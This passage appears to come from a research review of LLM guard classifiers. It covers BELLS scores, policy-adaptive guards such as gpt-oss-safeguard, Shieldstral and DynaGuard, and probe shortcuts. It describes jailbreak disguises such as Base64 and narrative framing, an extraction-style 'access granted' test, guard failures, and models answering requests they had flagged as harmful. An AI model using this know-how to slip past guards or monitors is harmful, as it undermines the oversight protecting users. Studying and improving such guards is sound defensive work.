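$$\text{BELLS score} = \tfrac{1}{4} D_{disguised} + \tfrac{1}{4} D_{plain} + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \text{FPR})$$

$D$ is the detection rate on harmful prompts, and FPR is the false-positive rate on plain benign prompts. The team weighted narrative attacks at about 0.70, syntactic attacks at 0.19 and generative attacks at 0.11 to keep narrative attacks from dominating $D_{disguised}$.

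| System | Kind | Detection, disguised | Detection, plain | False-positive rate | BELLS score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | General | 86.8% | 86.6% | 1.5% | 0.926 |
| Grok 2 | General | 89.0% | 84.0% | 7.2% | 0.896 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | General | 89.6% | 78.6% | 6.2% | 0.890 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | General | 82.7% | 80.7% | 11.5% | 0.851 |
| DeepSeek V3 | General | 60.5% | 76.4% | 0.7% | 0.839 |
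| Mistral Large | General | 64.4% | 87.0% | 10.6% | 0.825 |
| NeMo (NVIDIA) | Product | 79.5% | 86.2% | 18.9% | 0.820 |
| Lakera Guard | Product | 77.8% | 66.5% | 10.1% | 0.810 |
| LLM Guard (ProtectAI) | Product | 79.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.700 |
| LangKit (WhyLabs) | Product | 54.9% | 23.6% | 6.3% | 0.665 |
| Prompt Guard (Meta) | Product | 54.5% | 4.9% | 0.6% | 0.646 |

The headings of the two detection columns in the paper's results table appear to be swapped. The table lists LLM Guard's ordinary detection rate as 79.9% and its adversarial rate as 0.2%, but the paper's results by category, which cover only plain prompts, show LLM Guard at 0% in nine categories and 3.3% in the other two. CeSIA's *BELLS Leaderboard* has the same numbers with the headings exchanged, and the table above uses the leaderboard's headings. The swap doesn't affect the combined score, which weights both rates equally.

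A guard that flags nothing or flags everything scores 0.5. (The paper gives 0.66 for flagging everything, which doesn't follow from its formula.) Useful scores therefore lie between 0.5 and 1, and Prompt Guard's 0.646 is only 0.146 above the bottom of that range. GPT-4 scores 0.106 higher than NeMo, with about 0.087 of the difference coming from fewer false alarms and only about 0.019 from better detection.

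GPT-4 outscored every product by more than the margins of error, but the weaker general models are hard to distinguish by score from the better products. Mistral Large, for example, scored 0.825 ± 0.037, and Lakera Guard scored 0.810 ± 0.034. Lakera Guard also caught more of the disguised harmful prompts than either Mistral Large or DeepSeek V3.

### Judging the request or the disguise

LLM Guard caught about 80% of disguised harmful prompts and almost no plain ones. It also flagged 80% of disguised benign prompts, according to CeSIA, so it was detecting the disguise. In an example from the team's post, some of the products flag a request for a hot chocolate recipe inside a jailbreak template but let through a direct question about how to make a bomb.

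The leaderboard subtracts the share of benign prompts that a guard flags from the share of harmful prompts it flags. The difference for GPT-4 was 83 percentage points on plain prompts and 54 on disguised ones. It fell from 55 to 12 for Lakera Guard and from 68 to 7 for NeMo. The BELLS score leaves out false alarms on disguised benign prompts, so it understates GPT-4's advantage over these two products.

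A commenter on the team's post argued that those false alarms matter little, because ordinary users don't write jailbreaks and blocking all of them does little harm. If the main model already refuses plain harmful requests, a guard that detects only jailbreaks could be enough against unsophisticated attackers. The team replied that fiction writers use convoluted prompts for innocent purposes. It agreed that detecting jailbreaks has some value, but said the existing products were too unreliable on plain harmful content.

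A guard of this kind has more trouble with new disguises. LLM Guard caught every generative attack but none of the prompts in Base64 or hexadecimal code, and Prompt Guard caught 0.7% of syntactic attacks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 94.2% of narrative attacks, 90.2% of generative ones and 81.7% of syntactic ones. This fits the argument for general ability, since a model that can decode Base64 can read the request inside it. DeepSeek V3, also a general model, was less consistent and caught only 51.3% of the generative attacks.

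### The comparison with Llama Guard 4

The team also ran the 12B Llama Guard 4 on the plain harmful prompts. This is the study's most relevant comparison for chatbot guards because Llama Guard 4 is a dedicated classifier for harmful topics.

| Category | Llama Guard 4 | GPT-4 | Range of the six general models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment and discrimination | 56.7% | 96.7% | 96.7–100% |
| Malware and hacking | 80.0% | 96.7% | 90.0–100% |
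| Physical harm | 79.3% | 100% | 93.1–100% |
| Economic harm | 70.0% | 86.7% | 73.3–93.3% |
| Fraud and deception | 86.7% | 96.7% | 93.3–100% |
| Disinformation | 46.7% | 70.0% | 70.0–80.0% |
| Sexual and adult content | 55.2% | 82.8% | 75.9–96.6% |
| Privacy | 43.3% | 100% | 66.7–100% |
| Expert advice | 46.7% | 30.0% | 3.3–30.0% |
| Government decisions | 56.7% | 73.3% | 66.7–73.3% |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 70.0% | 100% | 100% |

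Llama Guard 4 did worse than all six general models in ten of the eleven categories. Averaged over the categories, it detected about 63% of the harmful prompts, while the weakest general model, DeepSeek V3, detected about 75%. With 30 prompts per category, a single verdict changes a category's score by more than three points, so the narrow gaps mean little. The gaps in harassment, privacy and weapons are too wide to be explained by chance.

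The exception is expert advice, where Llama Guard 4 beat every general model. Its taxonomy covers such advice and treats some of these requests as violations. A question about medication isn't obviously "harmful", so a general model with no other instruction will usually allow it. An operator could add a rule about expert advice to the general model's prompt, but the team didn't test how much that would help.

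Part of Llama Guard 4's deficit may come from the same mismatch in the other direction, since CeSIA's labels follow its own categories, not Meta's. The team published no false-positive rate for Llama Guard 4, so the comparison can't show which model better separates harmful from harmless prompts.

### Objections to the comparison

NeMo, the best of the five products, is NVIDIA software that prompts an OpenAI model to act as a guard, rather than a dedicated classifier. The team ran it with the default model at the time, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and a long default prompt. The comparison between GPT-4 at 0.926 and NeMo at 0.820 is therefore between two prompted general models. Mariaccia and colleagues use it as evidence that the underlying model matters more than an elaborate prompt. That is plausible, but the two systems differ in both model and prompt, so the result can't show how much each contributed.

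LLM Guard and Prompt Guard detect almost no plain harmful questions because they were built to catch jailbreaks and prompt injections (hidden instructions meant to take over a model). The team replied that real misuse takes many forms and that products should state their scope clearly. This is fair advice for buyers who expect either tool to catch everything, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning on harmful topics fails.

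The selection also left out strong dedicated classifiers, and Mariaccia and colleagues name IBM's Granite and Google's ShieldGemma as omissions. They deliberately chose products that an earlier benchmark, GuardBench, had not covered. GuardBench, which Elias Bassani and Ignacio Sanchez presented at the EMNLP language-processing conference in 2024, combines 40 safety datasets with prompts in English, German, French, Italian and Spanish. Its main evidence for prompting is that a general instruction-following model of similar size was competitive with the dedicated guards without any safety fine-tuning. Mariaccia and colleagues could not show this because their general models were the large flagship models of 2024.

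Dedicated guard models nevertheless did well on GuardBench later. IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* reports that the company's four best Granite Guardian models scored 85% or 86% across the 40 datasets, while guards from Nvidia and Meta scored between 76% and 82%. IBM had fine-tuned Granite Guardian only on English data. Prasanna Sattigeri, who led the project, attributed its success in other languages to the multilingual Granite model underneath. If he is right, the guard kept some of the base model's general ability after fine-tuning.

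Mariaccia and colleagues would probably not object to training a general model further. They recommend building guards from strong general models, and their example of a promising design is Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which are general language models fine-tuned on synthetic examples generated from written rules. Their "bitter lesson" is thus mainly about the capability of the underlying model.

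A further problem is that GPT-4 helped label the test data. It classified each prompt first, and people then checked the borderline and harmful sets. The paper acknowledges that this may give GPT-4 a slight advantage. The benign set matters most because the false-positive rate makes up half the score. A harmless prompt that GPT-4 classified as harmful was less likely to be in that set, so GPT-4's false-positive rate of 1.5% may be too low. But the advantage can't explain the whole result. With Claude's rate of 6.2%, GPT-4 would still score about 0.90, and DeepSeek V3, which didn't label any of the data, had an even lower rate than GPT-4.

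The benign prompts were also easy to classify. Another commenter pointed out that prompted models often flag requests for far-fetched reasons, and that questions such as whether the model likes going to the movies are too innocent to reveal this. Harmless requests that sound dangerous would be a better test. Even the measured rates would cause problems in a deployment where few messages are harmful. If 100 of 10,000 messages were harmful and plainly worded, GPT-4 would catch about 87 of them and wrongly flag about 149 harmless ones. Gemini 1.5 Pro would wrongly flag more than 1,100.

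The same commenter objected that a company using its main model to check every message roughly doubles its computing bill, and that the benefit for ordinary traffic doesn't justify the expense. That estimate may be too high for an input check, since the guard reads the message again but writes only one digit. The team suggested using a cheaper model from the same family, such as Claude Sonnet to monitor Claude Opus, and guessed that this would add about 10% to costs, but had not tried it. It also argued that for critical uses, a missed attack matters more than the extra cost or an occasional false alarm.

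Other researchers have found that fine-tuned models do better. Neill et al. (2024), in *GuardFormer*, report that their own efficient classifiers, trained partly on synthetic data, beat GPT-4o by an average of 21 F1 points across seven public datasets and four new benchmarks. As in other developers' tests of their own models, this result was not independently obtained. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025) describes jailbreak classifiers built on BERT, DeBERTa and GPT-2, all very small by current standards, which generalised competitively to new datasets and outperformed more expensive defences. The paper suggests, as one explanation, that public data already covers the variety of jailbreaks well enough for a simple classifier to learn it. CeSIA's own *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) gives a more direct reason for caution, since it found the best dedicated and general models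 equally good at detecting harmful content.

### Recognising harm and answering anyway

A model that can recognise a harmful request could simply refuse it, which might make it unnecessary to use the model as a separate guard. Mariaccia and colleagues tested whether models behave this way by giving them each prompt twice, once to classify as harmful or benign and once directly, as if from a user. They called a model incoherent on a prompt if it answered one it had classified as harmful or refused one it had classified as benign.

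Claude 3.7 Sonnet was incoherent on about 30% of the prompts, and Mistral Large and Grok 2 on more than 50%. These figures include refusals of prompts classified as benign, although the paper's abstract describes them as the share of recognised harmful requests that the models answered. The data also included borderline and disguised prompts. The share of clearly harmful requests that a model recognised and then answered could therefore be much lower.

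Some incoherence is also harmless. A model that must choose between 0 and 1 may give a 1 to the question about a free copy of Photoshop and still answer it properly by explaining the trial version. If prompted models flag too many requests, as the commenter suggested, a model that refused everything it flagged would be less useful and not much safer.

Recognising harm and refusing to help are separate behaviours. Developers train a chat model to be helpful in conversation, and the wording of a jailbreak can influence how it responds. When the same model works as a guard, it receives the jailbreak as text to classify and may output only a digit. This probably explains why a separate call to the same model can catch requests that it would have answered in chat. The operator needs no new model, only software that runs the check first and blocks the message if the output is 1.

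How much this helps depends on how often the model makes the same mistakes as a chat model and as a guard. Suppose that, out of 100 disguised harmful requests, it would answer 40 as a chat model and miss 13 as a guard. About 5 requests would get past both if the errors were unrelated, and all 13 would if the chat model also answered every request the guard missed. The incoherence figures show that the errors don't overlap completely, but the team didn't publish how many harmful requests would get past both.

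Using several different models as guards should reduce the overlap. The team had GPT-4o, Grok 2 and Gemini 2.5 vote on 100 prompts, some harmful and some benign. The vote detected 94% of the harmful ones, compared with 90% for the best single model, and only GPT-4o on its own had fewer false alarms. With so few prompts, the improvement amounts to a few prompts at most, and voting takes three model calls per message. The team also warned that higher accuracy on a fixed test set is not the same as robustness, because a determined attacker can keep rewording a request until it gets through.

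## The case for training a model to apply any written policy

Fine-tuning on labelled examples teaches a model one policy, while prompting relies on whatever skill a general model already has at applying rules. Developers of policy-adaptive guards try to train that skill directly by fine-tuning a model on many different written rules, so that memorising any one rule helps little and the model has to use the rule in its input.

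If this works, the gaming forum's operator needs neither labelled posts nor a frontier model. Whether it works depends mainly on how well the model can apply rules unlike those in its training data.

### How gpt-oss-safeguard works

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, takes a policy and a piece of content, writes out its reasoning, and then gives a label. For the aimbot post, it might reason that the policy bans requests for cheating software and that the post is one. If the label is wrong, the operator can look for the sentence in the policy that the model misapplied and rewrite it. But the reasoning is only a clue to what went wrong, because OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) warns that it can include invented content, such as language that doesn't reflect the operator's policy.

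OpenAI describes its training method only for Safety Reasoner, the internal tool on which it modelled the open release, gpt-oss-safeguard. According to OpenAI, the training rewarded the model when its label under a given policy matched human experts' judgment. OpenAI recommends gpt-oss-safeguard for new or changing harms, for subtle subjects, and for operators with too few examples to train a classifier, as long as they can accept a slower answer. Because of this delay, OpenAI itself screens content with smaller classifiers first.

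A guard model that follows written instructions may also follow instructions from the person whose messages it is checking. In one of OpenAI's tests, the system message forbade the model to say "access granted" unless a secret condition was met, and the user tried to make it say the phrase anyway. The untuned 20b model passed 63.9% of the time and the safeguard version 51.2%. For the 120b models, the figures were 78.0% and 72.8%. OpenAI doesn't know why the tuned models did worse. The test used chat, so it doesn't measure how often the text of a message could change the label a guard gives it.

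### What training added and what size added

OpenAI tested the 20b and 120b models with and without the safeguard training, so its results are close to a controlled comparison of training and size. In the main test, it gave each model several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if the label for every policy was right.

| Model | Multi-policy accuracy | OpenAI's 2022 moderation set, F1 | ToxicChat, F1 |
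|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |

Training added 11.5 points to the 20b model and 13.8 to the 120b model. Increasing model size from 20b to 120b added 0.4 points without the training and 2.7 with it. The tuned 20b model matched gpt-5-thinking, a general model that OpenAI treats as far larger.

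The two models differ less in computation than their names suggest, because the larger uses only 5.1B parameters for each token and the smaller uses 3.6B. Comparing them therefore provides little evidence about how much a model with five times the computation per token would gain.

Exact-match scoring also makes the gaps look large. OpenAI didn't publish the number of policies, but suppose there were eight and the errors were independent. A model with 90% accuracy on each policy would get all eight right 43% of the time, and a model with 87% accuracy would get them all right 33% of the time. A difference of three points per policy could then produce the whole gap between the tuned and untuned 20b models.

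On the two public benchmarks, where each item gets a single verdict, training added 2.5 to 4.2 points. Most of the harms in these sets are familiar, and a general model can recognise them with little help from a policy, so training had less to improve. On ToxicChat, gpt-5-thinking scored slightly higher than both open safeguard models.

A more serious problem is that the main test used OpenAI's own policies and labels, and OpenAI doesn't say whether it trained the model on those policies or similar ones. If it did, some of the gain would come from learning OpenAI's conventions, which is what a dedicated classifier does. A dedicated classifier can still do better with enough good labels, and OpenAI suggests training one for more complex risks. The case for policy-adaptive guards is therefore strongest where labels don't exist or the policy will soon change.

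### Shieldstral and one question per rule

Mistral's Shieldstral, a 3B model, is meant to offer the same flexibility without the written reasoning. Its input consists of an instruction that sets the context and strictness, a yes/no question that expresses one rule, and the content to be checked. A policy with ten rules therefore takes ten questions, and the model answers each with a single token. According to Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026), the model runs on one GPU with 16 GB of memory.

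The team put most of its work into the data. Of the 54.1 million training samples, 45.2 million came from public text datasets, 4.5 million involved images, and a language model generated the other 4.4 million. The public datasets use different categories and standards of strictness, so the team turned each one into yes/no questions and wrote instructions to match its standard. It used a strict instruction for jailbreak data and a lenient one for data about the quality of chatbot replies. The team varied the wording of the questions and instructions, and used a language model to find and remove samples with doubtful labels.

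Each harmful text then appeared with several questions. For a violent threat, the correct answer was "yes" to "Is this message unsafe?" and to a question about violence, but "no" to questions about harms the text didn't contain. This training is contrastive because the model has to give different answers about the same text.

The generated samples make the contrast much finer. In an invented example, the gaming forum bans both selling accounts and "boosting", where a strong player logs in as someone else and wins matches for money. The language model would start from an innocent post, such as "Finally reached gold rank after three months!", and rewrite it to break the rule against selling accounts but not the one against boosting: "Selling my gold-rank account, £20, message me." It would also write a question for each rule.

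| Question about the rewritten post | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| Does this post offer to sell a game account? | Yes |
| Does this post offer to win matches for someone else for money? | No |
| Does this post offer a paid shortcut to a higher rank? | Yes |

The third question comes from the broader category that contains both rules. A model that had learned only to spot posts that break some rule would answer yes to all three questions and get the second one wrong.

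Llama Guard's developers had used a simple form of this method by deleting the violated category from a prompt and changing the label to "safe". The Shieldstral team applied it to 73 narrow categories and deliberately paired closely related ones. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) describes a 9B guard trained with a related method, "Contradictory Example Training", which is intended to make the model interpret policies instead of memorising them. The paper reports accuracy that matches or exceeds that of frontier models in seven areas of harm.

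### What the contrastive pairs contributed

*Shieldstral* reports results on a validation set with narrow categories for each stage of training. The last stage merges three versions of the model by a kind of weighted averaging: 60% from the version trained on all the data, 30% from the version trained only on public data, and 10% from an ordinary chat version of the same base model.

| Stage | Precision | Detection rate | F1 |
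|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Public data | 90.8% | 46.0% | 61.1% |
| Public and generated data | 75.9% | 95.0% | 84.4% |
| Merged model | 92.0% | 85.7% | 88.7% |

Without safety training, the model never output "yes" and had an accuracy of 37.8%, so about 62% of the correct answers must be "yes". A guard that always output "yes" would have an F1 of about 77% on this set. After training on 45 million public samples, the model had a lower F1 than that because it missed more than half of the violations.

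The generated data fixed the misses, but the figures imply that the model then answered yes to about half of the questions where the answer was no, a mistake that contrastive pairs should prevent. Merging reduced that share to about 12%. The pairs were necessary for the final result but not sufficient. The same language models that generated the training pairs also produced the validation set, which probably favours the versions trained on those pairs.

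The final Shieldstral model averaged 84.9% F1 on the text benchmarks, the same as gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. On Mistral's separate test of adaptability, it scored 91.3%, compared with 94.1% for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. That gap is small given that Shieldstral produces one token, while gpt-oss-safeguard-20b writes out its reasoning at the highest setting. Shieldstral falls further behind in some languages. On harmful prompts in Indonesian, for example, its F1 was 55.5%, compared with 78.5% for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b.

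### How new the "new" categories are

The adaptability test has 52 narrow categories in 12 broad classes, none of them copied from the training taxonomy. For each category, a language model wrote one text that breaks the rule and another that breaks a neighbouring rule, and the guard answers the same question about both. These language models were different from the ones used to make the training data.

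But *Shieldstral* acknowledges that 10 of the 12 broad classes have rough counterparts in the training taxonomy. The number may be 12, since the paper's comparison puts drug crimes, cybercrime and property crime under a single training class for criminal activity. Some differences are little more than changes of name, such as "Indiscriminate Weapons" in the training data and "WMDs" in the test. Others change the boundaries between classes. The training taxonomy divides sexual content by how explicit it is, while the test divides it by consent.

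The test therefore shows that Shieldstral can follow new boundaries between familiar kinds of harm. That ability is useful to an operator with an unusual weapons policy. The test is much weaker evidence that Shieldstral can apply rules against boosting or against a shop's chatbot promising refunds, because neither taxonomy contains anything similar. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), which describes a benchmark for image guards, avoids some of this ambiguity by reporting separate scores for policy families used in training and policy definitions held out from training.

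### DynaGuard and rules that aren't about harm

*DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) starts from rules such as those on refunds. It cites Air Canada, which had to honour refunds that its chatbot had offered by mistake. Standard harm categories don't cover such an error.

The team wrote about 500 rules by hand, such as "Do not give discounts", and used language models to expand them to 5,000. It combined these into 40,000 policies and generated a conversation for each one. GPT-4o labelled the conversations against one rule at a time, because general models are most reliable that way. The guard, however, had to learn to check the whole policy at once. Human annotators agreed with 92.6% of the labels in a sample of harder cases. The training and test sets are both called DynaBench. The test set has 543 conversations that people outlined by hand, and none of its rules appear in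 the training set.

The most informative experiment trained the same general model, Qwen3 4B, on different data. WildGuard's test set covers familiar harms, and DynaBench covers new written rules.

| Training data | WildGuard, F1 | DynaBench, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0% | 26.7% |
| Public safety datasets | 79.6% | 33.3% |
| DynaBench policies | 68.0% | 75.4% |
| Half of each | 77.2% | 66.7% |
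| Half of each, with twice as many examples in the first stage | 74.5% | 71.8% |

Training on fixed harms barely improved performance on new rules, but training on varied rules raised the score on familiar harms by 27 points, even though the DynaBench data contains no list of harm categories. This is good evidence that the choice of training data matters and that rule-following carries over to some extent. However, the model trained only on varied rules still scored more than 11 points below the one trained on safety data.

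General models do better at this task than the 26.7% in the top row suggests. With reasoning switched on, the untuned Qwen3 8B scored 60.7% on DynaBench, compared with 73.1% for the finished DynaGuard model of the same size. That gain of about 12 points is a fairer estimate of what the training added. GPT-4o-mini scored 70.1%, and Meta's Llama Guard 3 scored 13.1%, even with a custom category for policy violations in its prompt.

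Hoover and colleagues also trained a version on labels alone, without written reasoning or the later reinforcement learning. It did just as well on DynaBench (75.9%) but scored only 53.2% on WildGuard. Reasoning may therefore matter most when the rules are furthest from the training data.

### Whether the guard uses the rule

A guard can give the right verdict without using the policy, because many violations look bad under almost any policy. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) tested this by deleting from each policy only the rule that a conversation broke, which changes the right answer from "unsafe" to "safe". Qwen3 4B switched its verdict to "safe" in 64% of cases, or 82% with reasoning, while DynaGuard 8B did so in only 36%.

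Li and colleagues also changed the order of the rules, which shouldn't affect the verdict. DynaGuard's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 74.2%, while Qwen3 4B with reasoning stayed at about 77%. They conclude that DynaGuard's training damaged an ability that the general model already had.

That may be too strong. The untuned Qwen3 4B caught few violations even with the full policy (F1 of 26.9%, against 56.6% for DynaGuard), so the 64% and the 36% may describe rather different sets of cases. The models also differ in size, and the paper proposes a rival guard. Still, the drop after shuffling is hard to explain unless DynaGuard relies partly on a rule's position in the list. An operator can run both checks on any policy-adaptive guard in an afternoon, needing new labels only for the deleted rules.

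### SafePyramid

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), from ByteDance and the University of Melbourne, is a more demanding outside test. It has 1,000 conversations in ten areas, including privacy, fraud and academic integrity. Each conversation comes with three policies of increasing difficulty, and the model has to name every rule that the conversation breaks.

- At level 0, each rule stands alone. A policy has about 16 rules, and the conversation breaks five or six of them.
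- At level 1, the policy has about 29 rules, and some depend on others. The forum's ban on discussing aimbots might have an exception for posts that report one to the moderators, for example.
- At level 2, the policy has a similar structure but uses invented concepts, defined in the prompt, so that the model can't rely on what it already knows about harm.

Guards that can only give a yes-or-no verdict can't list the broken rules, so the team also ran a version in which each prompt contains one rule and the parts of the policy that affect it. The scores below are the share of cases in which the model found exactly the right set of rules.

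| Model | Input | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | Whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Whole policy | 36.8% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | One rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | One rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | One rule at a time | 37.5% | 28.4% | 5.2% |
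| FlexGuard 8B | One rule at a time | 26.7% | 6.2% | 1.4% |
| DynaGuard 8B | One rule at a time | 6.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

These exact-match scores understate accuracy on individual rules. If the 16 rules were independent, a score of 54% would mean about 96% accuracy on each rule, and even DynaGuard's 6.5% would mean about 84%. But performance did fall from level 0 to level 1. Given the whole policy, gpt-oss-safeguard almost never got every rule right once rules had exceptions, while GPT-5.5 still did in about a third of cases.

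Most of that loss disappears when the model gets one rule at a time. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard goes from 2.0% to 42.3% at level 1, so it can usually apply a rule with its exceptions but can't sort out 29 of them at once. Shieldstral's format of one question per rule would avoid this difficulty, although Zhang and colleagues did not test that model. With one rule per call, somebody has to match the exceptions to the rules, and the number of calls grows with the length of the policy. *RePolicy* (2026) describes a guard for AI agents (systems that act through software tools) that does part of the sorting itself. It reads a short description of each policy in a library, picks the ones that seem relevant, and then gets their full text.

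Model size also mattered more here than in OpenAI's test. At level 1, with one rule at a time, the 120b model beat the 20b model by 14 points. At level 2, no model, including GPT-5.5, did well in either format, so none can yet apply an unfamiliar policy reliably from its text alone. Real policies are rarely this strange, and Zhang and colleagues describe the invented concepts as a diagnostic tool.

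Four frontier models, including GPT-5.4, wrote the benchmark's conversations and policies and voted on the labels, so any mistakes they share with GPT-5.5 would count in GPT-5.5's favour. Human experts checked random samples and agreed with over 90% of the labels. The scores leave out refusals, so they miss an advantage of training a model to label harmful material. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard refused 0.5% of the whole-policy cases, while GPT-5.5 refused 7.9%. The results include no untuned gpt-oss model, so they don't show how much OpenAI's training helped.

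### Guards on each other's tests

DynaGuard's successors mostly check what agents do. In *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3Guard, a dedicated classifier, on 10,939 examples, many of them in contrasting versions. For instance, the same record of an agent sending a document might appear under a policy that allows it and under one that forbids it. They tested the result on DynaBench and on their own test set, AdaptiveSafety. About half of the cases in each are violations, so guessing would score about 50%.

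| Model | AdaptiveSafety, accuracy | DynaBench, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, with the policy in its prompt | 58.9% | 51.9% |
| AdaGuard 0.6B | 82.6% | 51.4% |
| AdaGuard 4B | 89.3% | 71.8% |
| AdaGuard 8B | 89.5% | 76.8% |
| DynaGuard 8B | 64.1% | 80.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.1% | 83.1% |

AdaGuard 8B beats DynaGuard 8B by 25 points on AdaGuard's data and loses by 3 on DynaGuard's. Each guard has evidently learned the general skill of applying a written policy, plus something about the kind of policy and conversation in its own training set. GPT-5.2, which trained on neither set as far as is publicly known, beat DynaGuard on both datasets and AdaGuard on one.

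The smallest model, AdaGuard 0.6B, scores 82.6% on test data from the same source as its training data but does no better than guessing on DynaBench. The 4B and 8B versions score almost the same on AdaptiveSafety but differ by five points on DynaBench. A small model can evidently fit its training policies well without being able to apply different ones, and a test drawn from the same source doesn't reveal this. *UniGuard (2026)* reports a similar pattern. Adding written policies to the training of a 0.6B guard raised its score from 64.8 to 70.3 on a benchmark with policies from the same domain, but improved its DynaBench score only slightly.

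The results are more encouraging for the larger models. Training on about 11,000 examples raised Qwen3Guard 8B's score on DynaBench from near chance to 76.8%. Feng and colleagues caution that this doesn't establish zero-shot transfer. Still, it suggests that a developer who already has a dedicated classifier may not need Mistral's 54 million samples to make it follow written rules.

The obvious alternative to a guard is to put the policy in the agent's own prompt. Shang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPolicyForge*, compared the two at Amazon on ten families of policies about tools and resources. Every violation involved a permitted tool used in a forbidden way, so a list of banned tools would have caught none of them. The set-up with a trained guard cut the success rate of attacks by 40–44% in relative terms and blocked fewer legitimate actions. The comparison doesn't separate the effect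 of training the guard from the effect of having a second model check the agent, and an untuned general model given the same policy could also do that check.

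## What fine-tuned guards lose on harms they were not trained on

The case for policy-adaptive guards assumes that ordinary fine-tuning prepares a guard badly for anything new. Several studies have measured the loss, but they differ in what they count as new. Suppose the gaming forum has a guard fine-tuned on thousands of posts that ask for aimbots. Four kinds of change could cause it to fail:

| What is new | Example | Why the old training may not help |
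|---|---|---|
| The category of harm | Users start selling stolen accounts | No training example contains this harm |
| The wording | A user asks for "a little help with my aim" and never names the software | The harm is familiar, but the text looks like a harmless post |
| The line within a category | The forum now allows aimbots in single-player games | The same text needs a different label |
| The setting | An AI coding agent gets five ordinary-looking requests that together produce an aimbot | No single message looks harmful |

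A guard that had learned what makes a post a request for an aimbot would still label reworded requests correctly, because the new wording doesn't change the correct label. That skill wouldn't help if the forum changed its rules, since the guard can't apply a rule it has never been given. Poor results on disguised prompts are therefore weak evidence about how a guard would handle a rewritten policy.

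### Learning the source instead of the harm

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights to reduce errors on the training labels, and it can do this using any difference between the harmful and harmless examples. Developers often take the two groups from different collections. If the harmful examples are all short commands and the harmless ones are all office emails, a classifier can get every label right by checking for email formatting. It would also get a perfect score on a test set from the same two collections, but it would miss a harmful request written as an email.

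*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found shortcuts of this kind in probes. A probe is a very small classifier that reads another model's internal activations, the numbers that model computes while producing its output. The researchers took the activations at the last token of each prompt from seven general models with 4B to 72B parameters. They trained each probe on one harmful and one harmless dataset, without changing the general model's weights.

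The probes were at least 98.8% accurate on prompts from the same two datasets that were not used in training. The team then tested them on AdvBench and HarmBench, two other public collections of harmful requests. These covered mostly the same kinds of harm as the training data but differed in wording and source. The team also asked three of the models directly, zero-shot, whether each prompt was safe.

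| Model | Probe, familiar datasets | Probe, AdvBench | Probe, HarmBench | Asked directly, AdvBench | Asked directly, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 98.8–99.6% | 11.9–34.2% | 7.5–29.5% | 99.2% | 98.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.4–99.5% | 15.2–41.7% | 7.5–29.0% | 99.8% | 99.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 99.4–99.6% | 2.3–43.4% | 2.0–30.5% | 99.4% | 96.5% |

The ranges cover two different choices of harmful training set. When asked directly, the models also labelled at least 99.8% of harmless prompts correctly, so they weren't just flagging everything. The models could tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, but the probes had picked up something else from their activations.

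To find out what the probes relied on, the team had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt with something innocent but keep the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. Probes trained on the original prompts labelled only 8% to 37% of these harmless versions correctly. When GPT-4o rephrased the harmless versions of AdvBench and HarmBench, accuracy rose back to between 83% and 100%. Only the phrasing had changed, so the probes must have relied heavily on it. They also relied on alarming words, wrongly flagging 40% to 80% of a set of harmless prompts such as how to kill a Python process.

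The Qwen Team's matched pairs, like the bomb and the cake, should reduce this reliance on phrasing.

The experiment probably overstates how much a fine-tuned guard would lose. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so it can make more use of the model's general ability than a probe can. Training on only two datasets also makes shortcuts unusually easy to find.

### Holding out one dataset at a time

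Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained probes on much more varied data, with about 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets. About 47% of the prompts are malicious, including plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, and instructions hidden in emails or software tool output. The harmless prompts include office emails and everyday questions. Fomin merged two closely related datasets, which left 17 for testing.

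The usual test is five-fold cross-validation. The developer shuffles all the prompts together, splits them into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, then repeats this until each part has served as the test. Almost every test prompt then has many others from its own dataset in the training data, so a classifier that recognises the source can do well. Fomin's alternative is to leave out one whole dataset at a time:

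$$\text{LODO}_i = \text{Metric}\left(f_{\mathcal{D} \setminus D_i},\; D_i\right)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the full collection, $D_i$ is the dataset left out, and $f_{\mathcal{D} \setminus D_i}$ is the classifier trained on all the others. The metric can be accuracy or AUC. With 17 datasets, the developer trains 17 classifiers and tests each one on the dataset left out of its training. Probes train in minutes, but repeating the training for a guard with billions of parameters could take a great deal of compute.

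| Source of the activations | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, held-out datasets |
|---|---|---|
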